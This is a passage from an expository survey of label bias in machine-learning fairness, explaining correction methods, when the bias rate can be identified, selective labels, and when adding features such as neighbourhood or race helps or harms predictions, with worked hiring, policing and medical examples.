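Their result for any distribution of people requires a model that may decline to decide. With a limit of 0.2, the model would leave everyone whose true probability is between 0.2 and 0.8 to a human. If the best such model satisfies equal opportunity among the people it decides on, training on biased data under equal opportunity recovers its decisions. In a field where prediction is difficult, though, the model might decide on only a minority of people.

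Blum and Stangl dismissed demographic parity after finding a case where missing records make it fail. Sharma and Deshpande later worked out exactly when it succeeds. It succeeds in the employer's example because the best model accepts half of each group. They also considered recurring bias, such as when each round of biased data leads to the next. If every round also removes some of B's negative records, training under equal opportunity cannot keep recovering the best model indefinitely.

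Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) examined how much data is enough in practice in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*. They simulated Blum and Stangl's setting with missing positives, where equalized odds should work as well as equal opportunity, and measured how often the decisions of a simple seven-parameter model matched those of the best model.

| Training records | Average agreement with the best model |
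|---|---|
| 300 | 84% |
| 3,000 | 94% |
| 30,000 | 98% |

With 3,000 records, a model trained without any fairness requirement came closer to the best one when 20% or fewer of B's positives were missing. An organisation with a small dataset and mild bias might therefore do better to train its model without such a requirement.

Akpinar and colleagues then ran simulations that violated the condition on base rates. When the best model accepted 80% of A and 50% of B, the corrected model agreed with it on only 42% of people in B, which is worse than tossing a coin. The correction also failed when they mislabelled people in B at a different rate from people in A. That failure is not evidence against Blum and Stangl's main theorem, because the simulations used equalized odds, which Blum and Stangl had shown cannot correct mislabelled positives.

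### Writing the bias as a program

Real records often have several faults, and a formula that corrects one may not correct the others. *ProbLog4Fairness*, by Adriaensen and colleagues, lets users describe the faults they suspect in a short program that becomes part of the training. The program is written in ProbLog, a language of logical rules to which users can attach probabilities.

In one lending example, an applicant gets a loan if they can repay it and no bias intervenes, which it does 10% of the time for people from poor neighbourhoods. Mary and John can both repay, but only Mary lives in a poor neighbourhood, so she gets a loan with probability 0.9, while John is certain to get one.

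In training, a neural network (a flexible model with many adjustable numbers) estimates the true label from a person's features. The program converts this estimate into a probability for the recorded label, and training adjusts the network to bring that probability closer to the record. Suppose the employer writes a program in which managers mark down 40% of good workers in B. If the network gives someone in B a score of 0.30, the program predicts a good review with probability 0.18 (0.30 × 0.60). Since 30% of people in B with the same features have good reviews, training raises the score to 0.50, which gives the correct probability of 0.30. The employer can then discard the program and use the network's scores.

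For this one fault, the program gives the same result as dividing by (1 − *v*), but users can add to it. The basic version for label bias has four probabilities, one for marking people down and one for marking them up in each group. Users can set any of these to zero, add random mistakes that affect everyone, or apply several biases in sequence.

A program can also correct a faulty feature. Suppose the network gives a score of 0.8 to people with stable jobs and 0.4 to people without, and the program includes the assumption that 30% of women recorded as lacking a stable job actually have one. Each woman recorded as lacking a stable job then gets a score of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52.

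Adriaensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial datasets of 10,000 people, where they controlled the bias. When given the correct probabilities, it came close to matching a network trained on unbiased data, both in accuracy and in the gap between groups. It differed most clearly from other methods when the groups really did differ. Relabelling records and adjusting the finished model to equalise selection rates both removed the whole gap, while this method removed only the part that came from bias.

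They also gave the program wrong probabilities of label bias. Accuracy was highest when the program used the true rate, 30%, but small errors in that figure did little harm.

The data on 856 students were a harder test because the bias came from people. The researchers trained the network on the annotators' biased guesses and judged it against the exam results, using the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate. The program scored higher than relabelling, deleting the column for sex or equalising selection rates, but lower than a network trained on the exam results themselves. When the researchers judged the methods against the biased guesses instead, the other methods appeared better. An organisation without true labels would have seen only that misleading comparison.

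A simpler program, which assumed that annotators never passed a student who had failed, did better than the full one. Only 67 girls and 82 boys had failed the exam, which may have been too few to estimate how often annotators wrongly passed someone, and extra detail in a bias model helps only if its probabilities are roughly right.

The last test used photographs of celebrities with unreliable labels for whether the person's mouth was slightly open. Another team had cleaned these labels, and training on the cleaned versions raised the F1 score by 10%. The program achieved part of that gain using the original labels. It did best when it corrected for three related attributes (smiling, high cheekbones and blurry pictures) together instead of one at a time.

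In both tests, the researchers estimated the bias probabilities from true or cleaned labels, so the results show how well the method works once somebody has measured the bias. For organisations that have not measured it, they suggest checking a sample. Estimating *v* to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 184 people from group B whose true label is positive and whose recorded label is known. If half of B does good work, the employer would have to reassess about 370 people to find that many. If the estimate is 40%, the true *v* could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, and the share of good workers in B from 43% to 60%.

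## Can the amount of bias be learned from the data?

Every correction in the previous section needed either *v*, the share of good workers in group B whom managers marked down, or an assumption in its place, such as equal base rates. *v* cannot be learned from the reviews alone, and a wrong guess can do harm.

### Two histories behind the same reviews

In the earlier example, half of each group has relevant experience. In group B, 240 of the 500 experienced people and 60 of the 500 others have good reviews. One possible history is that 400 of the experienced people and 100 of the others did good work, as in group A, and managers gave bad reviews to a random 40% of those who did good work. Another is that managers reviewed everyone accurately, and only 240 experienced people and 60 others did good work.

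Both histories produce the same table of features and labels, so any calculation on that table gives the same result for both. Ten times as many reviews would only make the estimates of 48% and 12% more precise.

The right correction is different in each case. If managers marked down 40% of good workers, the employer should divide B's scores by 0.6, which raises the score of experienced people from 0.48 to 0.80. If the reviews were accurate, 0.48 was already correct. An employer that divided by 0.6 anyway and hired 500 of these people would expect 400 good workers and get 240.

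| Decision about group B | True errors if managers marked down 40% | True errors if the reviews are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone (no correction) | 500 | 300 |
| Accept experienced people (correction) | 200 | 320 |

Learning *v* and the scores together during training has the same problem. A score of 0.80 with *v* at 40% fits the reviews exactly as well as 0.48 with *v* at zero. Adriaensen and colleagues note that this makes the best classifier unidentifiable, meaning that no amount of such data would single it out. Their method doesn't set the probabilities this way because some of the solutions that fit equally well may be biased.

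The reviews do rule out some values of *v*. If managers choose at random and never praise poor work, *v* can't be above 52%, because the 240 good reviews would then imply more than 500 good workers among the 500 experienced people in B. So *v* is between 0 and 52%, and B has between 300 and 625 good workers. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) gives the general rule that error rates fit the data as long as the true probabilities they imply are possible.

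### What would make *v* identifiable

The employer could calculate *v* if it knew that particular people in B were good workers. Researchers call such cases anchor points. Suppose everyone who had won a national award was a good worker. If 60% of the award winners in B had good reviews, managers must have marked down the other 40%.

Usually nobody knows which cases are anchor points. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) describes the common procedure, which is to assume that the case with the highest estimated chance of a positive label is an anchor point. In the employer's data, the highest chance in B is 48%, so the procedure would put *v* at 52%, which is wrong in both histories.

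Their own method selects a set of records that are very likely to have a positive label and counts the labels in that set, so a bad estimate for one person matters less. The random part of the error shrinks with the square root of the number of records selected. Another part of the error depends on how many people in the set truly lack the positive outcome. If no kind of person is certain to have that outcome, more data will not remove this part.

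The method also assumes that errors depend only on the true label. If managers recognise outstanding workers in B but mark down average ones, the surest cases will show little bias, and the estimate of *v* will be too low.

Another solution would be to have several managers review each person. *InstanT* (2023) states a theorem that three labels per case are both necessary and sufficient to determine the error rates, provided that each label carries some information about the truth. Two are too few because two managers who can each err in both directions have four error rates. With the base rate, that makes five unknowns, but their pairs of reviews supply only three independent frequencies. With three managers, there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies.

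If three managers reviewed everyone in B, the two histories would look different:

| Good reviews out of three | People in B if each manager separately marks down 40% of good workers | People in B if all reviews are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 108 | 300 |
| 2 | 216 | 0 |
| 1 | 144 | 0 |
| 0 | 532 | 700 |

The calculation assumes that the managers make their mistakes independently. If all three were prejudiced against people who took parental leave, they might mark down the same 200 workers. Their reviews would then agree perfectly and match the last column.

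### Two assumptions about the record

Most organisations have neither anchor points nor three independent reviews, so whoever builds the model has to assume how a record relates to the quality it stands for. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes two common assumptions about this relationship. A college, for example, may want to select students for perseverance but have only their answers to a questionnaire.

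The first assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the record closely matches the quality itself. For the employer, this means that B has 300 good workers. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups hardly differ in the quality, so any large gap in the record comes from the measurement. Under this assumption, B has 500 good workers. Friedler and colleagues add that an organisation might adopt the second assumption as a policy, even if it believes the groups now differ, because it thinks people should not suffer for circumstances outside their control.

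Friedler and colleagues show that each assumption supports a different kind of rule. If the record is accurate, an organisation can treat similar people similarly by treating similar records similarly, although any yes-or-no decision will still give different results to some nearly identical people on either side of the threshold. If the groups are equal, giving them similar results ensures that the process as a whole does not create a difference between them. But if the record exaggerates a difference that is partly real, equal results put the better-performing group at a disadvantage.

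Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, worked out which fairness definition suits each assumption. They mainly want to prevent disparity amplification, which occurs when the gap between the groups' selection rates is larger than the gap in their true labels. In their test, a definition suits an assumption if, under that assumption, every model that meets the definition avoids amplification and a perfect model meets the definition. Demographic parity therefore suits "we're all equal", and equalized odds suits "what you see is what you get".

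Suppose the employer's model reproduces the managers' reviews exactly, accepting 500 people from A and 300 from B. It satisfies equalized odds when measured against the reviews. The 20-point gap in its selection rates matches the gap in good work if the reviews are accurate, but there should be no gap if the two groups do equally good work.

Demographic parity has the opposite weakness. If the 20-point gap is real, equal selection rates limit accuracy to 90%. Equal predictive value does not limit amplification whether or not the gap is real, because a model can satisfy it while selecting nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in the other.

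Blum and Stangl showed that equal opportunity can also work when the groups are equal, but their proof assumes that managers choose at random whom to mark down.

Yeom and Tschantz think neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. They propose a compromise in which a share α of the recorded gap is real. If α is one half, B has 400 good workers, and the model's selection rates may differ by up to 10 points. An employer that then set α to zero would limit its accuracy to 95%. If it set α to one, it would permit a gap twice as large as the real one. Choosing α requires the same knowledge as choosing *v*.

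### Does bias always justify equal selection rates?

Demographic parity is not always the right response to a biased record or an unjust difference between groups. Measurement error alone does not justify it. Suppose 400 people in B did good work and managers marked down 100 of them. An employer that accepted 500 people from each group would have to include at least 100 from B who did not do good work.

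Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, examine a more careful version of the claim. They distinguish people's potential at birth, the abilities they develop, and the record of those abilities. In this version, a model should satisfy demographic parity if and only if the groups began with equal potential and either injustice has made their abilities differ or the record is biased. They reject this with two counterexamples in which all measurements are accurate.

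The first concerns a severe disorder that affects children from birth. Every group has the same natural risk, but pollution during pregnancy raises it. Because of discrimination, more mothers in the green group than in the orange group live near chemical factories. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but gives the child recurrent migraines for life. A test identifies perfectly which children need the treatment.

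Suppose 20 of every 1,000 green children and 10 of every 1,000 orange children would have the disorder. To equalise treatment rates, doctors would have to leave some green children ill or treat some healthy orange children, giving them migraines. Nobody would benefit, so nobody has a complaint against unequal rates, even though the difference in risk is unjust.

In the second counterexample, a city sends out rescue drones after a flood. The orange group lives mostly in the crowded centre and the green group mostly in the suburbs, and neither injustice nor measurement error explains why. A drone saves more people in the centre, so a model that maximises lives saved might give orange people ten times the chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues argue that fairness calls for more equal chances. They admit this example is less conclusive, because equal chances would mean fewer lives saved, and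 they would accept a compromise.

The first counterexample works because the treatment harms anyone who does not need it, so everybody wants the correct decision. Jobs and loans are different because many people want one whether or not the model's prediction about them is right. Hertweck and colleagues reply that a place at an overly demanding university can also do harm. The counterexample disproves the general rule, but it does not show that equal selection rates are wrong in hiring.

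### Evidence from outside the record

An employer that does not want to assume a value for *v* needs information that its managers did not produce. The most direct source is a second assessment of some of the same people. If managers marked down 200 good workers in B, then 200 of the 700 people in B without a good review, or 29%, did good work, whereas none of them did if the reviews were accurate.

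Suppose an assessor who cannot see anyone's group or earlier review re-examines a random 20 of those 700. If managers marked down 200 good workers, the chance that the sample includes none of them is about one in a thousand. A small sample is enough to tell the two histories apart, although a precise estimate of *v* takes several hundred assessments. The new assessor must not share the managers' bias, which is hard to ensure if both rely on the same complaints or sales figures.

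Nobody can check whether a person committed a crime that police never recorded, but a survey can ask people about their own conduct. Suppose 10% of residents in each of two neighbourhoods say they used illegal drugs in the past year, and police arrested 2% of residents for it in the first neighbourhood and 1% in the second. If the answers are equally honest, police arrested drug users at twice the rate in the first neighbourhood. Yeom and Tschantz cite evidence that police arrest black Americans at a higher rate than white Americans for the same crime.

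A survey of this kind can establish each group's base rate, but not which individuals the police missed. If one group is more reluctant to admit offences, the survey has its own label bias.

Sensor records don't depend on people being honest. A speed camera photographs every speeding car that passes, so researchers can compare its records with the tickets that officers wrote on the same road. If officers ticketed one group more often for the same speed, researchers can measure the difference. This works only for conduct that a device can detect, and only where someone has installed one. Coverage can also be uneven, as with Boston's pothole app, which relied on people who owned smartphones.

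Experiments with matched applications measure how decision-makers behave. Researchers send employers equivalent applications with randomly assigned names that suggest different groups, so a consistent difference in the replies must come from the names. If 30% of the applications under group A names and 18% of those under group B names lead to an interview, employers passed over 40% of the B applications that they would have pursued under an A name. Blum and Stangl cite randomised studies to support their assumption that reviewers score one group's résumés too low.

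Such an experiment can prove discrimination at the stage it tests. It does not measure how many real applicants in each group are qualified, and the 40% would not apply to performance reviews, which other people write about employees they know. Equal reply rates would not prove that the reviews were fair, either.

### Searching for mislabelled records

Some researchers try to find the individual labels that are wrong. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, train a separate model for each group and score every person with a model trained without that person's label. Within each group, they then delete records labeled negative that score at least as high as the average record labeled positive, and records labeled positive that score no higher than the average record labeled negative.

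In the employer's group B, people with good reviews have an average score of 0.41 and the others 0.25. The method would delete the 260 experienced people without a good review, who score 0.48, and the 60 inexperienced people with a good review, who score 0.12. If managers marked down 40% of good workers, these 320 records include 160 of the 200 wrong labels. If the reviews were accurate, all 320 labels are right. The method deletes the same records in either case.

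Li and colleagues' method treats a surprising label as a mistake, which is reasonable only if the features nearly determine the true label. They first tested it on 10,000 artificial cases that met this condition. In the smaller group, the positive and negative cases formed two clusters more than four standard deviations apart. The researchers mislabelled 40% of that group's positives, 20% of the larger group's negatives and 5% of the remaining cases. Their method found more of the errors than an earlier version that trains one model for everybody. The earlier version left the smaller group's positives with a higher error rate than deleting records at random did, because it applied a pattern that held mainly for the larger group.

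They also tested the method on social media posts about young adults and older people. The labels to be checked were answers to a single question about whether a post was hate speech. They judged these labels against a more careful measure, which combined ratings on eight aspects of each post and left out inconsistent raters. The method again found more errors than the earlier version, and about the same share of the records it deleted were really wrong. This is better evidence than the artificial test, although the more careful measure also came from human judgements.

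Li and colleagues assume that the chance of an error depends only on a person's group and true label. *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2023) makes a stronger assumption, that false positives occur only in the privileged group and false negatives only in the disadvantaged one. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* applies a similar search to the outlines that annotators draw on images. The method can flag suspicious labels without a set of clean labels, but correcting them requires knowing which group has the cleaner labels.

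Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, start from the model's mistakes. For each training record, they estimate how much the model's error on a misclassified test case would change if that record counted slightly more. For training record *j* and test case *k*, the estimate is

influence = −*g*ₖ · *H*⁻¹*g*ⱼ

Here *g* is the gradient, which measures how the error on one case responds to small changes in the model's internal numbers, and *H* measures how sharply the total training error curves around its minimum. If the result is positive, the training record makes the mistake worse, so its label may be wrong.

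They tested this on images of handwritten 4s and 9s, after relabelling a random fifth of the 9s in the training data as 4s. At one cutoff, the method flagged almost 90% of the roughly 1,190 wrong labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones, or about 40 images.

The results were much weaker on chest X-rays, where they had changed a fifth of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative. Mislabelled records still had higher influence on average, but in one example they made up only three of the ten most harmful records. The model had 11 million adjustable numbers, so they calculated influence from its last layer alone, which may partly explain the weaker results.

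The test labels in these experiments were unaltered. An employer that took its test cases from the same managers' reviews would not count the model's rejection of a marked-down worker as a mistake, so it would have no error to trace back. To use the method, it would first need some trusted labels, and it could use those to estimate *v* directly. The search could then help it decide which of the remaining reviews to check by hand.

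### Outcomes that nobody observes

So far, every person has had a label, even if it was wrong. With selective labels, some people have none, such as applicants a lender refused, defendants a court jailed or candidates an employer turned down. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy measured only on people with known outcomes may be misleading. For example, if the defendants a court kept in jail would not have reoffended, a model that rated them as dangerous would look more accurate than it was.

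Missing outcomes for rejected people are a problem for definitions of fairness that depend on outcomes, but not for demographic parity, which compares only decisions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes two ways to handle them, which are to measure fairness only among accepted people or to fill in the missing outcomes with another model's predictions. If that model learned only from accepted people, its predictions are reliable only if rejected people with the same features would have behaved the same way. They may not have if, for example, a loan officer refused someone because of something in their conversation that wasn't recorded in the data.

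A lender can calculate a range for the repayment rate without guessing the missing outcomes. Suppose it received 1,000 applications from people in group B with the same features, lent to 600 of them, and was repaid by 480. Anywhere from none to all of the 400 it refused might have repaid, so the repayment rate for all 1,000 is between 48% and 88%.

That range is too wide for most purposes, but a modest assumption narrows it. If the refused applicants were between 0 and 20 percentage points less likely to repay than the accepted ones, the rate is between 72% and 80%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops methods for calculating such ranges for risk scores and measures of accuracy. It recommends that researchers report these ranges and justify the assumed limits using their knowledge of the field.

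Liu and colleagues show that a range can sometimes settle a practical question. They ask whether an organisation could replace its current model with one that makes fewer mistakes in both groups without widening the gap in selection rates. Suppose that two equally large groups each include 100 applicants with the same profile. In each group, loan officers lent to 70 of these applicants, of whom 15 repaid and 55 defaulted, and refused the other 30. The current model would approve everyone with this profile, and an alternative would reject them all.

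| What the 30 refused applicants would have done | Current model's errors | Alternative's errors |
|---|---|---|
| All repaid | 55 | 45 |
| All defaulted | 85 | 15 |

The alternative makes at least 10 fewer mistakes in each group, whatever the missing outcomes were. Liu and colleagues prove that it is enough to check the case most favourable to the current model, where it predicted every missing outcome correctly. If an alternative is still better in both groups there, it is better in every possible case. They also show how to construct the alternative with the largest guaranteed improvement.

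If loan officers had lent to only 50 of the 100, and 10 had repaid and 40 had defaulted, the current model would make 40 errors in its best case, and the alternative would make 60 in that same case. The lender therefore could not be sure that the alternative was better.

The result applies to yes-or-no outcomes, with accuracy measured by the share of mistakes and fairness by demographic parity. It also requires the data to include recorded cases of each outcome for every kind of applicant. The paper is a preliminary draft from October 2026, and its software and first applications are still in development. It treats recorded outcomes as correct, which is a safer assumption for loan repayments than for arrests.

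The employer can use a range for *v* in the same way. If it reassesses a sample of workers and estimates that *v* is between 30% and 50%, experienced people in B have a 69% to 96% chance of doing good work, and the others have a 17% to 24% chance. An employer that accepts anyone with a chance above 50% would make the same decisions for any *v* above 4%, which includes the whole range. An employer that wants to be 80% sure would accept the experienced people only if *v* is at least 40%, so it would have to reassess more workers before deciding.

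## When does more information reduce bias, and when does it add to it?

Adding or removing features or records in the training data is easier than reassessing workers, which takes time and money. The usual advice is to include everything if the labels are right, because training can ignore whatever doesn't help. If the labels are biased, an extra feature may help the model predict the bias.

### Two people with the same arrest record

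Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one in a heavily policed area and one in a lightly policed area. Police catch more offenders in the heavily policed area, so it takes fewer offences there to build up the same record. If the areas themselves have little effect on behaviour, the person there has probably committed fewer offences and will probably commit fewer in future, but may still be more likely to be arrested again.

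Suppose 1,000 people live in each area, and the same 200 of them offend every year. Each year, police arrest a random 60% of offenders in the heavily policed area and 30% in the other, and they never arrest anyone innocent.

| Area and last year's record | People | Offend this year | Arrested this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed, no arrest | 880 | 80 (9%) | 48 (5.5%) |
| Lightly policed, no arrest | 940 | 140 (15%) | 42 (4.5%) |
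| Heavily policed, arrest | 120 | 120 (100%) | 72 (60%) |
| Lightly policed, arrest | 60 | 60 (100%) | 18 (30%) |

A model trained on arrests that uses the area as an input predicts a risk of 5.5% for people with clean records in the heavily policed area, against 4.5% for those elsewhere. People with clean records in the heavily policed area are more likely to be arrested, but less likely to offend. Adding the area to a model that uses only past arrests lowers its total squared error on arrests from 130.5 to 126.9, but raises it on offending from 247.7 to 251.9. An organisation that tested the model only on arrest records would see the improvement but not the increased error on offending.

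### When to leave a feature out

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove more generally that a model trained on the observed label will predict the true label better without an extra feature if, among people who are alike in every other feature, the extra feature goes with a higher observed label but a lower true label, or the reverse. The result also holds if the feature has no relation to the true label among these people. It assumes that the model's prediction changes linearly with the feature.

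Their exact formula for the change in error shows how far the result extends. Among people alike in everything else, let *c* be the amount by which the observed label rises with each unit of the feature, *t* the amount by which the true label rises, and *V* the variance of the feature. Adding the feature then changes the average squared error on the true label by

*V* × *c* × (*c* − 2*t*)

If the labels are right, *c* equals *t* and the change is −*Vt*², so the feature can only help. The change is positive, and the feature does harm, if *c* and *t* have opposite signs, or if they have the same sign but *t* is less than half the size of *c*. A feature can therefore predict the true label and still make the model worse, because the model relies on it too heavily.

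In the employer's data, group A has 500 good reviews and group B has 300, so *c* is 20 percentage points. Suppose group membership is the only feature. If managers marked down fewer than 100 good workers in B, the true gap is more than 10 points, and adding the group column makes the scores more accurate. If they marked down more than 100, the employer should leave the column out and give everyone a score of 0.4.

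The preprint *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) gives equations for a simulated population in which policing and behaviour both affect arrests. With the published paper's settings, the opposite-signs condition holds only while the correlation between neighbourhood and offending is below about 0.09. But leaving out neighbourhood gives better predictions of offending until that correlation reaches about 0.38.

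The preprint also proves that the usual advice holds when the observed label differs from the true one only by random error unrelated to the features, in which case *c* and *t* are equal again. The harm comes from errors that the features can predict.

### Arrests and medical costs

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compared two models using 25,918 felony cases from one large US county between 2013 and 2019. One model used age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. They knew who was rearrested but not who reoffended, so they simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. In their formula, a 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of reoffending if the arrest was in an ordinary district. The chance for a similar person arrested in a heavily policed district depends on a number, ρ, that they vary. When ρ is −0.5, for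 example, the chance is 31%.

The model without the district predicted simulated offending better whenever ρ was negative, while the model with the district did better once ρ was sufficiently positive. The simulation can't establish the value of ρ in the county. The researchers do cite evidence that enforcement differs between places. In Seattle, concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for black people delivering drugs than for white people doing so. Another study used mobile phone movements to measure speeding and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even for the same amount of speeding.

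Their other case study is about programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Health systems often choose patients by predicting their future medical costs, but costs understate the needs of black patients. The researchers trained two models to predict future costs. One used 150 features. The other used 128, all describing current health, and left out past costs, race, sex and age. The researchers then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

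For every programme size the researchers tried, the smaller model found more patients with high needs and selected more black patients. This is stronger evidence than the arrest study because it includes a measure of need. The data were a synthetic copy of real patient records, made to protect privacy. The researchers also removed all 22 features together, so the result doesn't show what removing race alone would do. Diagnoses may also miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor.

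Even a small sample with true labels can show which features help. When no such sample is available, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend simulating several plausible relationships, as they did for arrests, and being wary of features that aren't directly related to the risk.

### When the error is in a feature

Giving a model group membership can make it fairer if the labels are right but a feature is less reliable for one group. As in the earlier example, half the people in each of the employer's groups have relevant experience, and 80% of experienced people and 20% of the others do good work. This time the reviews are accurate, but the personnel files record experience for everyone in A who has it and for only half of the people in B who do.

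| Experience on file? | Group | People | Good workers | Score without the group column | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | A | 500 | 400 | 80% | 80% |
| Yes | B | 250 | 200 | 80% | 80% |
| No | A | 500 | 100 | 32% | 20% |
| No | B | 750 | 300 | 32% | 40% |

A blank entry is weaker evidence of inexperience in B than in the other group, because 250 of the 750 people in B with no experience on file actually have it. A model without the group column treats a blank the same way in both groups, so it underrates these 750 people on average. Adding the column makes the average prediction right for both groups, but the model still can't identify the 250 people whose experience wasn't recorded.

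In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) looked for this effect in predicting colorectal cancer. They used data on 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 from the southeastern United States, 69% of whom were black. Family history is a known risk factor, but doctors don't always ask about it and patients don't always know it.

Black participants had a slightly higher rate of cancer over ten years than white participants (1.5% against 1.3%), but fewer of them reported a family history (5.9% against 8.4%). Their odds of reporting a family history were 0.68 times those of white participants, and their odds of answering "don't know" were 1.69 times as high. In separate analyses that took account of age, a reported family history was associated with 1.74 times the odds of cancer for white participants and 0.98 times, effectively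 no difference, for black participants.

The researchers then compared two models that shared features including age, sex, screening history and habits such as smoking. One model also used race and could weight family history differently for each race.

| | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of reported family history on the odds, white participants | × 1.26 | × 1.80 |
| Effect of reported family history on the odds, black participants | × 1.26 | × 1.02 |
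| Odds for black relative to white participants, no family history reported | not modelled | × 1.38 |
| AUC, black participants | 0.608 | 0.611 |
| AUC, white participants | 0.612 | 0.613 |
| AUC, everyone | 0.606 | 0.613 |
| Black share of the higher-risk half | 66.1% | 74.4% |

The gains in AUC are tiny, and the gain for the whole sample could be due to chance. The change in who counts as high-risk is much larger. Without race, the model underestimated the risk of black participants and overestimated that of white participants. If a health service offered screening to the higher-risk half, removing race from the model would move some screenings from black patients to white patients.

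Poor recording of family history can explain only part of this. About 94% of black participants reported no family history, and the model moved them up the ranking mainly because of the factor of 1.38. Zink and colleagues attribute that factor to several causes, including unequal access to screening and care. Reported family histories would also remain informative even if others were missing. If a true family history multiplies the risk by 1.74, and 10% of the black participants who reported none actually had one, a reported history would still multiply the risk by about 1.62. Some reports of family history may have been wrong, or chance may have lowered the estimate for black participants, which has a range of uncertainty from 0.72 to 1.29. But the pattern persisted when the researchers accounted for income, education and insurance, and when they defined family history and cancer in other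 ways.

A second cancer study, *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023), had more mixed results. It followed 4,230 patients in southern California after surgery. Adding race and ethnicity made the risk estimates for black patients better calibrated. At the study's 5% risk threshold, it also reduced the share of recurrences missed among Hispanic patients from 12.0% to 9.2%. But the largest gap in false positive rates between groups grew from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. By the study's measure of net benefit, which weighs recurrences found against unnecessary follow-up, black and white patients were slightly better off without the race term. The study correctly concludes that including race improved fairness on several measures, but a hospital that cared most about false positives would reach the opposite conclusion.

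### The race multiplier for kidney function

Doctors usually use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. For years, the standard US formulas raised the estimate for black patients, by 21.2% in one formula and 15.9% in another (*Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*). The justification was that black Americans had more creatinine in their blood because they had more muscle (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025, *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*).

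The multiplier made black patients' kidneys appear healthier. According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, US patients can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant once their estimated kidney function falls below 20 (in millilitres a minute, adjusted for body size). With a multiplier of 1.159, a black patient's estimate had to fall below 17.3 before multiplication to meet that threshold. A white patient with an estimate of 18 would have qualified, but the multiplier raised a black patient's estimate from 18 to 20.9, so that patient had to wait.

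In 2021, a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended removing race from the formula used to estimate kidney function. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that the national transplant network required a new formula, refitted without race, from July 27, 2022. At first the requirement covered only new registrations, so it did not help black patients whom the old formula had already delayed.

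The labels here were sound, because researchers can measure kidney function directly by injecting a substance and tracking how fast the body clears it. The problem was a feature, creatinine, whose level depends on more than the kidneys. Race was a crude stand-in for the other things that affect creatinine, and it raised the estimate of kidney function for all black patients, however muscular they were.

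*Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (Yan, Williams and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 studies with 44,721 participants. Creatinine formulas that included race tended to overestimate black patients' kidney function. Deleting the race term without refitting the rest of the formula could instead cause underestimates. The largest, 12.3 units, came from an old formula altered this way, but in a study that included only 37 black people. Formulas based on cystatin C, a protein in the blood, did not need a race term to come within 0.5 units of measured function, on average, for both black and other patients.

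For decades, lung tests compared black patients with a lower standard for healthy lungs. If pollution, poverty or poor housing has damaged a group's lungs, a standard based on that group's average treats the damage as normal. In 2023, European and American lung specialists endorsed formulas without race. These give black patients lower scores, which can qualify them for help but also exclude them from jobs or treatment. Horsfall and colleagues report estimates that the change would double black adults' eligibility for disability compensation, but also disqualify more of them from jobs such as firefighting. When researchers gave surgeons hypothetical cases, the change cut referrals of black patients for lung cancer surgery from 79% to 53%.

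KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes how a growing number of medical specialties and institutions are moving away from race-based tools. The cancer studies suggest that they should test each tool for accuracy and for its effect on who gets care before abandoning it.

### Is the error in the features or the label?

If the labels are accurate but a feature is less reliable for one group, adding group membership lets the model learn how much to rely on that feature for each group. But if the labels are biased against a group, adding group membership, or a feature that reveals it, lets the model learn that bias. Zink and colleagues likewise warn that race adjustment may not help a model trained on a biased label.

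Whether adding race helps also depends on the direction of the label error. Medical costs understate the needs of black patients, so a model that uses race to predict costs will rank them too low. Suppose instead that doctors miss more cancers in black patients than in white ones. The recorded difference in cancer rates would then be smaller than the true difference, and adding race would improve the predictions but not fully correct them. In the formula above, *t* would be larger than *c*.

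Many datasets have both faults. Suppose the employer's files omit the experience of half of B's experienced workers, and managers also mark down 40% of B's good workers.

| People in B | True share of good workers | Score without the group column | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience on file | 80% | 69% | 48% |
| No experience on file | 40% | 22% | 24% |

The group column slightly improves the scores of people whose experience is missing, but badly lowers the scores of everyone else in B. Overall, the employer would do better without it. Correcting only the reviews would reduce the total squared error on true work quality more than either choice of columns, and correcting only the files would reduce it further.

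### More records with the same fault

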